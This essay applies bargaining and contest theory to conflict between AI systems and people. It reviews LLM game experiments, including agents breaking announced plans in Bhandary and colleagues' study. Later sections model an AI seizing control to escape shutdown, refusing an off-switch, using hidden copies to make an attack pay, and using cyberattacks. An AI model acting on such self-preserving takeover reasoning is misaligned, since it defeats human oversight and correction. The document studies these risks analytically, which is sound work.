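Party 1 can expect 630 from fighting today. If it waits, party 2 will later offer it only enough to prevent a war. That offer will be worth 270 in the next period, which is worth 243 today. To keep the peace now, party 2 would have to hand over another 387, but the current prize is only 100, so party 1 attacks.

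Both parties would prefer a permanent division to war if it gave 70 per period to party 1 and 30 to party 2. The division would be worth 700 to party 1 and 300 to party 2, who expects only 270 from the war. But after one period party 2 would be strong enough to demand new terms.

Powell gives a general condition under which this kind of war is certain, whatever bargaining procedure the parties use. Let F be what the rising party can expect from fighting now, F′ what it could expect from fighting in the next period, and S what the parties save by avoiding a war today. There is war if

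δF′ − F > S.

In the example, F is 270, F′ is 630 and S is 100. The left side is 0.9 × 630 − 270 = 297, nearly three times the savings from peace. Party 1 would still attack even if party 2 gave up the whole current prize and let party 1 have all the later savings from peace, because party 1 would receive only 433 by waiting.

A gradual change is much less dangerous. If party 1's chance of winning fell from 70 to 30 per cent over ten periods, by 4 percentage points each time, party 2 could buy peace with 95 in the first period, 92 in the second and smaller amounts after that. Party 1 would accept because party 2 could always pay enough to cover what party 1 would lose by waiting one more period. The size of a shift therefore matters less than how much of it happens between payments. The speed of change matters for the same reason when AI systems are gaining power.

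Access to credit can help for the same reason. If party 2 could borrow against its future income, it might be able to pay the 387 at once. But a loan solves the problem only if the lender can expect repayment, so party 2 must still make a believable promise, to the lender instead of its rival. Powell also mentions outside help, such as foreign aid.

The risk is greater when the current prize is unusually small. Powell uses this to interpret Acemoglu and Robinson's work on coups. In a bad year, a rich elite may be able to overthrow a government that represents the poor. The government would like to prevent the coup by offering low taxes, but one year of low taxes is worth little, and the elite expects the government to raise taxes once the threat has passed.

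Powell argues that a first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's (2007) summary of his reasoning, a party that doesn't strike first lets the advantage pass to its opponent, which is like a large and sudden shift in power. Bargaining over territory that affects military strength can also cause such a shift, in this case through the concession itself.

Commitment problems can also explain why learning more about a rival sometimes makes a state more willing to fight. In the simplest bargaining models, a fully informed state always makes the concession that prevents war, but Powell thinks this is a strange way to describe Britain in 1939. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became surer of Hitler's aims and less willing to satisfy them. This suggests that uncertainty doesn't fully explain the war, but it doesn't show that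 Powell's condition was met.

The condition is hard to test directly because researchers would have to measure what each side expected from fighting at two different times. Powell notes that the required shift may seem too large to be common. A party that foresees its decline can also spend more on arms, which may reduce the shift. If so, a large economic shock might not cause an equally large shift in military power.

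### Holding back to avoid an attack

A party that expects its growth to provoke an attack has a reason to grow more slowly. In the last example, party 2 expects 270 if a sudden rise in its strength provokes a war. If it gains the same strength over ten periods, it can avoid war by giving up most of the prize in the early periods, and it still expects 370 overall.

Party 2 can keep to this path without a binding promise as long as party 1 would notice a sudden acceleration in time to attack. Party 1 would then respond to a rush to full strength by going to war, unless its chance of winning had already fallen to about 38 per cent. If party 2 could grow in secret, the threat of war would not restrain it, and party 1 might attack at the start because it could not rule out secret growth.

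Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, study a different kind of restraint. A rising state that shares a market with a declining one decides whether to remove its trade barriers. The rising state's power will grow either way, but keeping the barriers for now makes the market worth less to the declining state if it attacks.

Suppose an open market is worth 100 per period, the discount factor is 0.9, and the declining state's chance of winning will again fall from 70 to 30 per cent. War costs each state 100 once and destroys nothing else. With an open market, the declining state expects 700 − 100 = 600 from attacking now. Waiting is worth at most 280 to it, even if it receives this period's entire prize, so it attacks.

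If barriers hold the market at 40 per period and a war would make them permanent, attacking is worth 0.7 × 400 − 100 = 180 to the declining state. Waiting is also worth 180, because it can expect a share of a fully open market later. The rising state therefore doesn't have to pay anything to keep the peace, and it removes the barriers once power has shifted. The rising state loses 60 in the first period by keeping the barriers, but it can expect 760 in total, compared with 200 if it opened the market at once and had to fight.

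Restraint works here because war destroys the chance of opening the market. If the winner could remove the barriers itself, the declining state would again expect 600 from attacking. Liu and Wen note that their result requires war to make efficient trade sufficiently less likely, though not necessarily impossible. The rising state must also prefer restraint to war. If both sides' losses from fighting would be small, it may open the market and fight over the larger prize.

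Liu and Wen cite work by Schram in which the declining state also acts, using low-level conflict to slow its rival's rise, which can prevent a larger war. Beviá and Corchón mention that a rich party could discourage a poor attacker by destroying some of its own wealth. They consider this less effective than paying the attacker, because it doesn't give the attacker more to lose.

Liu and Wen use their model to interpret trade between the United States and China, treating a trade war as the "war" in the model. They argue that Chinese trade barriers helped keep economic relations peaceful before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Removing the barriers then made the market more valuable and China's rise faster, which gave the United States more reason to start a trade war in 2018.

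The timing is consistent with this account, but Liu and Wen don't show that Chinese leaders kept the barriers to avoid an attack. Governments often protect domestic industries for other reasons. The model also assumes that the winner of a trade war permanently gains the entire market, or at least a division of it that reflects the winner's strength at the time. Tariffs that a government can change from year to year give a declining state less protection against its rival's future strength.

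## Testing the predictions on people and language models

In a laboratory contest, the experimenter chooses the contest success function, explains it to the players and has a computer draw the winner with the probabilities it gives. When players depart from the prediction, the cause must therefore be how they choose, not an incorrect formula. They may miscalculate, dislike risk, care about fairness or enjoy winning. Because the experimenter sets the formula, such an experiment cannot show which formula fits a real war.

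### How much people spend

For *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013) recruited 104 students at a private American university. Each student played one of three games for 30 rounds, with a new random opponent every round. In the simplest game, two players competed for a prize of 60 under the ratio form, with m at 1. The formula mV/4 predicts that each player will spend 15, leaving the pair with 30. The students spent 29.3 each on average, leaving the pair with 1.4.

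People in contest experiments commonly spend more than the equilibrium amount. Kimbrough and Sheremeta report an excess of 50 to 200 per cent, which practice reduces but does not remove. A 2012 survey of contest experiments by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta also found that conflict costs more than the theory predicts.

One explanation is that people enjoy winning. In earlier experiments by Sheremeta, people spent money to win a prize worth nothing, and in Martin Shubik's dollar auction, bidders often pay more than a dollar. If enjoyment alone explained the spending of 29.3, winning would have to be worth about 57 on top of the prize of 60, since (60 + 57)/4 is about 29.3. Other researchers suggest that players misjudge the odds or miscalculate. Players would also spend 29.3 if they treated the contest as more decisive than it was, with m at about 1.95. But misjudging the odds wouldn't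 lead anyone to pay for a worthless prize, so the enjoyment of winning probably plays some part.

The models do better at predicting which way spending will change. *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) reports that a 1998 experiment by Durham and colleagues broadly supported the paradox of power, in which poorer players gain on richer ones. In a 2001 experiment, Carter and Anderton made attack more effective relative to defence, and players adjusted in the direction theory predicts.

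### Letting rivals toss a coin

Kimbrough and colleagues tested their prediction that rivals will let a fair coin decide only if they are about equally strong. They recruited 180 students to compete for a prize of 100. In the very unequal pairs, each unit the stronger player spent counted as four, and in the nearly equal pairs it counted as 1.5. Players could choose the coin in only some sessions. They kept the same opponent for 15 rounds, then switched between the strong and weak roles and played 15 more against someone new.

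The theory predicts that the nearly equal pairs will always use the coin and the very unequal pairs never will. The nearly equal pairs did use it more often, but only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the very unequal pairs.

Some error was inevitable, because any mistake moves the result away from a prediction of 0 or 100 per cent. The stronger player also had little at stake. It lost 14 on average by choosing wrongly, while the weaker player lost 46 from a contest in one case and 34 in the other. Weaker players rarely refused the coin, and stronger players started most of the contests.

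Overspending probably made strong players more willing to accept the coin. When no coin was offered, the very unequal pairs spent 45 in total instead of the predicted 32, and the strong and weak players spent about the same amount. A strong player who wins 80 per cent of the time and spends about 23 can expect 57, only 7 more than the coin is worth. Some nearly equal pairs refused the coin, perhaps because they wanted to win by competing, though the experiment did not test for this. Overspending can't explain their refusal, because it makes the contest even worse for them.

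Two other predictions held. The strong and weak players spent similar amounts, and both spent less when they were more unequal.

### Paying a rival to stay out

In the other two games that Kimbrough and Sheremeta ran, one player could offer the other, the responder, a payment before the contest. In the binding version, a responder who accepted gave up any claim to the prize. The responder can expect to earn 15 from a contest, so theory predicts that the first player will offer 15 and the responder will accept.

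Proposers offered 26.2 on average, and responders rejected about a third of the offers. They accepted 17 per cent of offers below 20, 69 per cent of those between 20 and 40, and all of those above 40. The average rejected offer was 23.3, but players who went on to the contest could expect only about 3.5 from it. A responder who cared only about money and understood the odds would have accepted nearly all these offers.

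People also reject low offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. The same dislike of unequal treatment may explain the rejections here, especially since chance decided who made the offer. But the players who offered the least as proposers also tended to reject the most as responders, which suggests that some preferred to compete.

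In the non-binding version, the responder could take the payment and compete anyway. Self-interested responders would always do that, so no proposer should offer anything. Yet proposers made an offer 68.5 per cent of the time, and 14 per cent of pairs avoided the contest. When responders did compete, they spent less after accepting a payment (22.9 on average) than after rejecting one (28.6). This is some evidence that a payment works as a friendly signal, although responders who accept payments may be less combative to begin with.

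The table shows how much of the prize remained after both players' spending in the two experiments.

| Game | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Very unequal, no coin | 68% | 55% |
| Very unequal, coin available | 68% | 76% |
| Nearly equal, no coin | 52% | 45% |
| Nearly equal, coin available | 100% | 76% |
| Equal, no payments | 50% | 2% |
| Equal, non-binding payments | 50% | 31% |
| Equal, binding payments | 100% | 71% |

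Players did better in every case when they had a way to settle, including the two cases where theory predicted no benefit. But where theory predicted complete peace, players still wasted about a quarter of the prize. Predictions based on self-interest therefore underestimate people's willingness to settle in some games and overestimate it in others. Both experiments enforced the result of the coin toss and the binding agreements, so they show whether people will accept a settlement but not whether they will keep one that nobody enforces.

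### Making peace after a fight

Lacomba and colleagues studied what players do after a fight. In their game, each player divides an endowment between fighting and earning income. If neither spends anything on fighting, both keep everything. Otherwise, the ratio form with m = 1 gives each player's chance of winning, and the winner chooses how much of the loser's income to take. A self-interested winner takes it all, and in equilibrium each player spends half the endowment on fighting, the same fraction as in the guns-and-butter model.

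In two other versions, the loser can destroy its own income, either before or after learning how much the winner wants. The loser gains no money by doing this, but Lacomba and colleagues found that it could reduce spending on fighting and leave players better off overall when they met a new opponent every round. A winner can expect less from a loser who is willing to destroy its income, so there is less to fight for. Models that assume the loser has no reason to resist leave out this deterrence.

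Players also spent ten rounds with the same opponent, and they fought much less than when their opponents changed. Some pairs stopped fighting altogether, often after heavy fighting at the start. For that to happen, a player first had to risk spending little on fighting, or win and leave the loser's income alone. In theory, keeping the same opponent should make no difference, by what game theorists call backward induction. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, so nobody can be rewarded for holding back in the round before, and the same reasoning extends to the first round.

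Durham and colleagues found little sign that repeated play leads to lasting peace. Lacomba and colleagues suggest this was because the earlier game had no completely peaceful outcome and gave winners no chance to show restraint. If they are right, a defeated rival may learn more from how the winner treats it than from anything the winner could do before the fight.

A defeated player starts the next round with a full endowment, so these results do not contradict the argument that a long future can favour war. Testing that argument requires a game in which fighting now weakens the rival in later rounds. Lacomba and colleagues cite a 2009 study by McBride and Skaperdas as one example.

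### Language models deciding whether to attack

Researchers can have large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play a game by describing it in a written prompt and asking for a move. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) did this with four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

In each round, two agents running on the same model simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes from best to worst without giving numerical payoffs: attacking an agent that does nothing, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. The game stops after ten rounds, but the basic prompt describes the number of rounds only as unknown.

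Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there were exactly ten rounds, or letting them send public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, making 320 games in total. The table shows how often the games ended in an attack. The figures for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known to last ten rounds | Public messages |
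|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The basic game can't be used to judge which models play well. In a single round, attacking is better whatever the other agent does. Over many rounds, restraint can be better if the agents value continued peace enough, but they are given only a ranking of outcomes, not how much peace is worth. GPT-5 and Sonnet read the same prompt in different but reasonable ways. GPT-5's notes emphasize avoiding the worst outcome, while Sonnet's describe a series of peaceful rounds that an attack would end.

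The clearest result is that every model attacked in every game once it knew when the game would end. Three-quarters of these attacks came in the first round, as backward induction predicts, and the models often gave that argument in their notes. But some of Lacomba and colleagues' human pairs made peace over their ten rounds. The models may be better at this reasoning than people, or they may be repeating an argument that appears in many game theory textbooks.

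A third agent makes war more likely partly because one attack is enough to start a war, so the risk rises even if no agent becomes more aggressive. If each GPT-5 Mini agent attacks half the time, two of them go to war 75 per cent of the time and three of them 87.5 per cent. The same calculation for all four models gives an average war rate of about 71 per cent with three agents. The observed rate was 81.3 per cent, and most of the difference comes from Sonnet, which never attacked in the two-agent basic game.

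The timing of the attacks casts doubt on Chupilkin's claim that public messages reduced them by building trust. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second round onward, but almost all the attacks came in the first round (51 of 52 in the basic game and 33 of 34 in the version with messages). The content of the messages therefore can't explain why the version with messages had fewer first-round attacks. The agents may have held back because they knew they could communicate later, or because the prompt was different.

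### Agents that can eliminate each other

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, ran a more complex game with 20 GPT-5 Mini agents for up to 40 rounds. Each agent starts with 15 units of productive capacity and 5 of military force, and it can attack only its neighbours in a network. Some production and some military force use up a shared environment, and everyone loses if it runs out.

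The larger force always wins, as in the most decisive contests. Both sides lose as much force as the defender had, and the attacker can then take one unit of capacity for each unit of force it has left. An attacker with 10 units of force against a defender with 3 loses 3 and can take up to 7 units of capacity. Against a defender with 8, it loses 8 and can take only 2. An agent with no capacity left is out of the game.

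When agents could see their neighbours' holdings, the number of attacks nearly tripled. In bargaining models, knowing a rival's strength can help the parties settle, but these agents could not offer a settlement. When luck plays no part in a fight, an attacker that knows its neighbour's strength also knows whether it will win.

Bhandary and colleagues also let agents announce whom they would attack next. The environment collapsed in 40 per cent of runs without announcements and 7 per cent of runs with them. But with announcements, the average number of attacks per run rose from 303 to 334, and the share of agents still in the game at the end fell from 65 to 35 per cent. Part of this change may reflect longer games, because a collapse ends the game early and leaves less time for attacks.

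Agents did not do what they had announced 44 per cent of the time even without permission to lie, and 65 per cent of the time with it. Most of these mismatches were threats that an agent did not carry out or attacks on a different target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2 per cent of announcements. Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, even when an agent may have changed its mind after seeing new information.

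The model of conquest among kingdoms predicts that decisive contests will continue until one ruler controls everything. In the runs with announcements, a single agent took over only 5 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the model assumes that fighting destroys nothing, while fighting in these runs destroyed a large part of both forces. The prompt also included the false claim that agents could restore the environment, which may have affected how urgently they competed for resources.

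### When models cooperate

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Pro in a game with the same payoffs as a ratio-form contest with m = 1. Each agent bids for a resource, receives a share equal to its fraction of the total bids and pays its bid. If the resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and has a net gain of 0.5.

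When Gemini agents were prompted to maximize their profit in the current round only, their bids settled at the equilibrium. People in Kimbrough and Sheremeta's simplest game spent almost twice the equilibrium amount in an equivalent contest. But the prompt also included the profit formula and an instruction to calculate, so mistakes and the enjoyment of winning were unlikely to affect Gemini's bids much.

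Another prompt told the agents that they would all gain by lowering their bids together. It advised them to signal with a low bid, match a rival that did the same and punish one that took advantage. In one trial, the agents cut their bids from 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.2, and across three trials they approached the best joint result. If both bid 0.1, each earns a profit of 0.9, but a selfish agent in the last round could raise its profit to about 1.2 by bidding 0.35 instead. The agents cooperated more than the one-round equilibrium predicts, but the prompt had told them how to cooperate.

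Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game between two firms that choose how much to produce. The agents started at the equilibrium of 5 units each and by the fifth round had cut production to 3.75 each, the level that maximized their joint profit. One of them raised production in the ninth round, and they abandoned cooperation in the tenth. The coming end of the game changed these agents' choices only in the last rounds, whereas it usually affected Chupilkin's agents from the start. One likely reason is that a betrayed firm can retaliate in the next round, while an attack in Chupilkin's game ends the game.

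Both agents also switched abruptly from cooperation to selfish play when one valued the market much more than the other. This resembles the finding that people are more willing to toss a coin when they are nearly equal. However, Yao and colleagues attribute the agents' behavior to reasoning about fairness, while the coin-toss model relies only on self-interest.

Small changes in the instructions can therefore move the same model from the equilibrium to near-complete cooperation. Chupilkin checked that no single model was responsible for his main results, but he used only one wording for each version of the game. He also warns against treating the models' notes as a direct view of how they decide, since the models wrote them because the prompt asked for them. Such experiments can show how a particular model responds to a particular description of a conflict, but they are poor evidence about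 how states or people would behave.

A closer test of the attack condition V(p − s) > c would give agents numbers for the prize, their holdings, their chance of winning and the cost of fighting. Researchers could then vary the cost to see whether attacks stop at the point the condition predicts, and whether wording the same numbers differently changes that point. None of these three experiments with language models does this. Chupilkin ranks the outcomes without numbers, Bhandary and colleagues make the outcome of a fight certain, and Yao and colleagues' agents cannot attack.

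## Applying the models to AI agents with their own resources

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that AI systems with goals unlike people's would usually trade or compromise with people instead of fighting them. His main reason is that war wastes resources that rational, well-informed parties could share. He also points out that economic models of conflict already assume parties with completely different aims, yet do not predict constant war.

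The models support part of this, since some settlement is better for both parties than war as long as they agree on their chances of winning. But an AI agent could still have a strong reason to attack if nobody offers that settlement, and the parties might fail to find it or keep to it.

In an online reply to Barnett, the programmer Wei Dai wrote that economists still seem confused about war. They have proposed many models without agreeing on which one best explains why wars happen, so Dai sees no strong reason to trust the theory over one's own judgement. His description of the field is fair, but we can still ask whether AI agents would meet the conditions under which each model predicts war.

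Barnett sees no good reason to expect the usual causes of war between people and advanced AI. Goldstein disagrees. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he applies Fearon's bargaining model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and argues that hidden information and commitment problems would be especially severe. An exchange between Barnett and Dai partly inspired the paper, according to the forum post of the same title that introduces it.

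### What each side could gain by attacking

If an AI agent holds 1 per cent of resources worth 100 and has an even chance of winning all of them in a fight, it would gain 49 on average from fighting, before costs. By the attack test, V(p − s) > c, it attacks if fighting costs it less than 49.

An even chance is a strong assumption for an agent with so few resources. If strength depended on resources alone, an agent with 1 unit against 99 would win 1 per cent of the time when m is 1 and about 9 per cent when m is 0.5. To have an even chance, it would have to use each unit 99 times as effectively as people use theirs. The example therefore describes an agent whose power comes from skill, perhaps at taking over other people's computers, and who could become powerful long before it had many resources.

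The mismatch can also give people a reason to attack. Suppose AI agents have earned 30 of the 100, but people could still defeat them 95 per cent of the time. People hold 70 and expect 95 from a fight, before costs, so they gain by seizing the agents' property if fighting costs them less than 25. An AI that becomes rich while people can easily shut it down has reason to fear them, even if it has no wish to attack.

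### What a settlement would leave for people

When an AI would gain by attacking, people may be able to buy peace, but the price could be very high. If the AI wins with probability p and loses c by fighting, the settlement range allows people to keep at most

(1 − p)V + c.

The table applies this to a total of 100.

| AI's chance of winning | AI's cost of fighting | Most that people can keep |
|---|---|---|
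| 50% | 10 | 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 2 | 3 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, people who hold 99 would have to hand over 39. In the last row, where the AI is certain to win, people can bargain for no more than it would cost the AI to defeat them. Goldstein leaves much stronger AI out of his analysis because the cost of conflict to the stronger side shrinks as the gap in power grows. He compares such an AI to a person stepping on an anthill.

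A small share could still be worth a lot if AI made the economy much larger. Suppose the total grows from 100 to 10,000 and war would destroy 2 per cent of it. Even if the AI were certain to win, people could then keep up to 200, about twice what they hold now. But if the AI would lose a fixed amount of 2 by fighting, people could keep only 2, however large the economy became.

People also need land and food before any such growth arrives. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would occupy about 4 per cent of the world's land, not counting farms. If people needed at least 5 of the 100 to survive and a war would cost the AI only 2, the AI would reject every settlement that kept everyone alive.

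People could get better terms by increasing what the AI would lose in a war, for example by preparing to destroy the data centres and power stations it would otherwise capture. The threat would have to be believable, but carrying it out would also harm people, who depend on many of the same power stations. Barnett's claim that both sides would prefer a deal to war can therefore be true even when the deal is a disaster for people.

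### Whether the two sides would agree on the odds

Goldstein argues that an AI's strength is unusually hard to measure. Researchers score AI systems on sets of questions and tasks, but there is no obvious way to convert those scores into a chance of winning a war. There have been no wars between AI and people to learn from. Developers train AI systems instead of programming their plans by hand, so they often don't know how a system will pursue its goals, especially in unfamiliar conditions. People can estimate the size of a data centre from outside, but they learn much less from that about what its software could do in a fight.

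Goldstein recognizes that two parties can be very uncertain and yet agree on the odds. He still expects disagreement, because AIs and people may analyze evidence differently and each side may bluff. People may also refuse to believe that an AI could be more than a docile tool, in which case they will see nothing to bargain about.

Dai gives the example of an AI that puts its chance of winning at 99 per cent while people put their own at 50 per cent. The two estimates add up to 149 per cent, so no settlement satisfies both sides unless the combined cost of a war would be more than 49 per cent of the value at stake.

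Barnett accepts that human error could lead to war with AI. But he doubts that replacing one side with a more rational party would make things worse, because people already misjudge one another and most of them live in peace most of the time. Dai replies that people have at least been able to learn from many wars with other humans. Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and war games that include AI.

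An AI could try to prove its strength by demonstrating it. For cyberattacks this may be self-defeating, because many exploit a flaw that the defender does not know about. Once the AI shows what it can do, the defender can look for the flaw and repair it. The attack could then lose its value, as a secret plan does when the enemy learns it.

### Cyberattacks, copies and backups

Hwang's estimates of m come from battles between armies and are no guide to how decisive a cyberattack would be. If a small group of skilled attackers could defeat a huge, well-funded defence almost half the time, resources would hardly matter, so m would be very low and the party with the least property would have the most to gain from fighting. If success instead required enormous computing power and the side with more of it nearly always won, m would be high, and the richer side would have more reason to attack.

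The advantage of surprise may matter more than m. An attacker that knows of an unrepaired flaw in its rival's defenses may lose the chance to exploit it by waiting, and the rival may be in the same position. Both could then have a reason to strike first, even if their holdings matched their strength.

An AI can also copy itself, which affects what it loses by being defeated. Suppose an agent holds 20 of the 100, would win 15 per cent of the time and loses 2 by fighting. If defeat cost it everything, it would expect 13 from an attack and stay at peace. If hidden copies allowed it to keep 10 after a defeat, it would expect

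0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 10 − 2 = 21.5,

and it would attack.

But backups also make a surprise attack on the agent less useful, because people gain little by destroying the copies they can find if others survive and can retaliate. The agent therefore has less need to strike first out of fear. Backups thus make an agent bolder and its rival more cautious. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a defeated agent could recover, since a copy of the software is little use to an agent that has lost every computer able to run it.

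### Rapid growth and off-switches

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to gain power quickly. Training with more data and computing power has predictably improved AI systems, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI may increasingly help design better AI.

Powell's condition for preventive war can be used to calculate how quickly an AI's power would have to rise to make war certain. In the earlier example, the prize is 100 in every period, the discount factor is 0.9 and war destroys a tenth of the total. If the AI has a 5 per cent chance of winning today, war is certain when both sides expect that chance to exceed about 18 per cent in the next period. A slower rise leaves room for the AI to compensate people as it gains power, if it has something to give them.

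Goldstein supports the claim that AIs can gain abilities suddenly by citing tests on which language models improved abruptly when trained with more computing power. This is weak evidence about war, because a jump in a test score need not mean a jump in the chance of winning. An AI that suddenly learned to solve a type of problem might still depend on people for electricity and repairs.

He proposes limits on how fast AI abilities grow and on the use of AI to improve AI. In Powell's model, such limits can help even if the AI eventually becomes just as powerful, because they make the shift in power more gradual. They work only if people can detect secret growth in time.

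Some bargains would themselves shift power. Goldstein's main example is an off-switch. Suppose an AI with an even chance of winning a fight accepts an off-switch in return for half of the 100, and the switch reduces its chance to 5 per cent. If fighting costs people 5, they can now expect 90 from attacking the AI, compared with the 50 they hold under the bargain. An AI that foresees this will refuse the switch. People would face the same problem if they let an AI improve itself in return for a promise of good behaviour.

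Goldstein sees no obvious compromise in either case. One possibility is to divide control of the switch among several parties with different interests, so that no single party could use it to seize the AI's property. People would gain less safety from such a switch, but the AI would have less reason to reject it.

### Keeping a war limited

Even parties that fight may prefer to limit the damage. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore holds back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

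Human enemies have often relied on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, obvious stopping places that both sides recognize without an explicit agreement. A coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point. Goldstein thinks many of these would be missing in a war with AI. An AI may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return for the safety of their own, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

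He suggests creating substitutes, such as a territory for AI systems, possibly in Antarctica. He also suggests, following the physicist Leo Szilard, publishing a list that matches each human city to a computer cluster that people would destroy if that city were destroyed.

The attack test implies that the prospect of unlimited war should discourage both sides from starting one, because it raises the cost of fighting. Agreed limits would lower that cost and so make starting a war somewhat more tempting. Goldstein's proposals are therefore better suited to reducing the harm from a war that has already begun than to preventing one.

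### Disputes between AI agents

Two AI agents in a dispute might be able to solve problems that human governments can't. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes how each agent could make a copy of itself for the other to examine. The copies could inspect each other and report only what the agents need to reach a bargain. This would avoid the usual problem with inspections, which can expose a party's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

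The agents might also be able to make binding promises. Clifton mentions that they might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If they handed their resources over to it, neither would have the means to break the agreement. Governments have no comparable option, and neither did the agents in the language-model experiments described earlier.

Clifton gives several reasons why capable agents might fight anyway. Early in AI development, agents may be able to start a destructive conflict before they know how to inspect one another or build trustworthy successors. An agent that spends time making itself easier to inspect may fall behind a rival that does not. Some agents may also be so complex that a rival could learn how willing they are to fight only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

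Greater power to make promises can create a new problem, because an agent can also bind itself to an aggressive demand. In the earlier dispute over 100, where each party expects 30 from a fight, suppose each agent can either commit to insisting on 60 or remain flexible. The table shows what the first agent gets.

| | The other is flexible | The other insists on 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent is flexible** | 50 | 40 |
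| **First agent insists on 60** | 60 | 30 |

An agent does better to insist if the other agent is less than 50 per cent likely to insist. If each agent believes this about the other, and both commit before learning what the other has done, they fight. Each may have chosen sensibly given what it knew, and neither lied about its strength or broke a promise.

One remedy Clifton discusses is to attach a fallback to each commitment, so that two agents whose demands clash move to a second round of bargaining instead of fighting. Agents would have to include the fallback before the dispute starts. Clifton also warns that partly improving agents' ability to make commitments could increase the losses from conflict, because it might encourage them to make threats and carry them out.

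Training may also produce agents that are too willing to fight. If developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by harming its opponents as well as by raising its own score. Clifton compares this to the evolutionary pressures that may favour spite.

The attack test shows how much spite could matter. Suppose an agent values each unit that its rival loses as much as it values a gain of α units for itself, and that a fight costs both of them c. It then attacks if

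V(p − s) > c(1 − α)/(1 + α).

When α is 0.5, the right-hand side is c/3, so a fight that costs each party 20 deters the agent only as much as a cost of about 7 would deter a selfish agent. When α is 1, the cost does not deter the agent at all.

Inspection and binding promises are harder to arrange between AIs and people than among AIs. People may be able to examine an AI's code without understanding it well enough to predict what the AI will do. People have no code for an AI to examine, and a government can't replace itself with a successor built to honour a treaty. Barnett's optimism therefore seems more justified for disputes among advanced AI agents than for those between AIs and people, although people could still suffer in a war between AIs.

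### An agent that people can switch off

People who distrust an AI may simply shut it down. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that must decide whether to accept this risk or seize control. The agent earns 1 in every period while it is running, and people shut it down for good with probability q in each period. With a discount factor of δ, cooperating is worth

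1 / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

If the agent takes over, it pays a one-time cost C and earns nothing in the first period, but it is then safe forever. That is worth

δ/(1 − δ) − C.

The agent takes over if the second amount is larger. The table shows the highest cost at which a takeover pays.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per period | Takeover pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.7 |
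| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 1% | Never pays |
| 0.5 | 50% | Never pays |

A patient agent is more dangerous here because it has more future earnings to protect. This matches the argument that a long future can make war more attractive if one victory permanently removes a rival.

Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds, which makes attacking look better than it would be. Suppose instead that a failed takeover leads to immediate shutdown and that an attempt lowers the agent's payoff by 1. The agent would then attack only if its chance of success were at least 52 per cent with the figures in the first row, or about 93 per cent with those in the second. An agent that people are unlikely to shut down has more to lose, so it needs better odds before it will attack.

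Saklakov also argues that if an agent loses nothing by taking over, no stable peace is possible, because people who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first. In his game, people can only trust the agent or strike it. A bargaining model would also let them make an offer, such as a lower chance of shutdown in exchange for useful work. His conclusion therefore depends on leaving out settlements or assuming that neither side could rely on one.

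An agent that would lose by taking over can cooperate in equilibrium, but peace is still not guaranteed. Saklakov calls this a security dilemma, in which each side may attack because it expects the other to. He also concludes that an agent with human-friendly values would never attack, but he builds this into the model by giving such an agent an enormous cost of confrontation. The result therefore shows the benefit of successful design but doesn't explain how to design such an agent.

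### Property rights and trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for a legal solution to this kind of conflict. They explain that under current law, AI systems are the property of the companies that create them and have no rights or duties. A company has good reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals only partly match the company's. An AI that wants to achieve its current goals therefore has reason to resist.

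They model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. Threatening the AI with punishment would add little deterrence, because it already expects people to shut it down.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that, as AI became more powerful, people could convincingly promise to respect a right not to be shut down. Such a right also makes the AI better off only by making people correspondingly worse off. Salib and Goldstein instead recommend giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, which the law already gives to corporations.

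A court could not enforce an agreement between two sides not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as trading computing power for a new medicine. Salib and Goldstein argue that the combined value of many such deals would eventually exceed what either side could gain from war.

The table illustrates the logic with invented figures for what the AI gets, and the game is the same for people.

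| | People stay peaceful | People attack |
|---|---|---|
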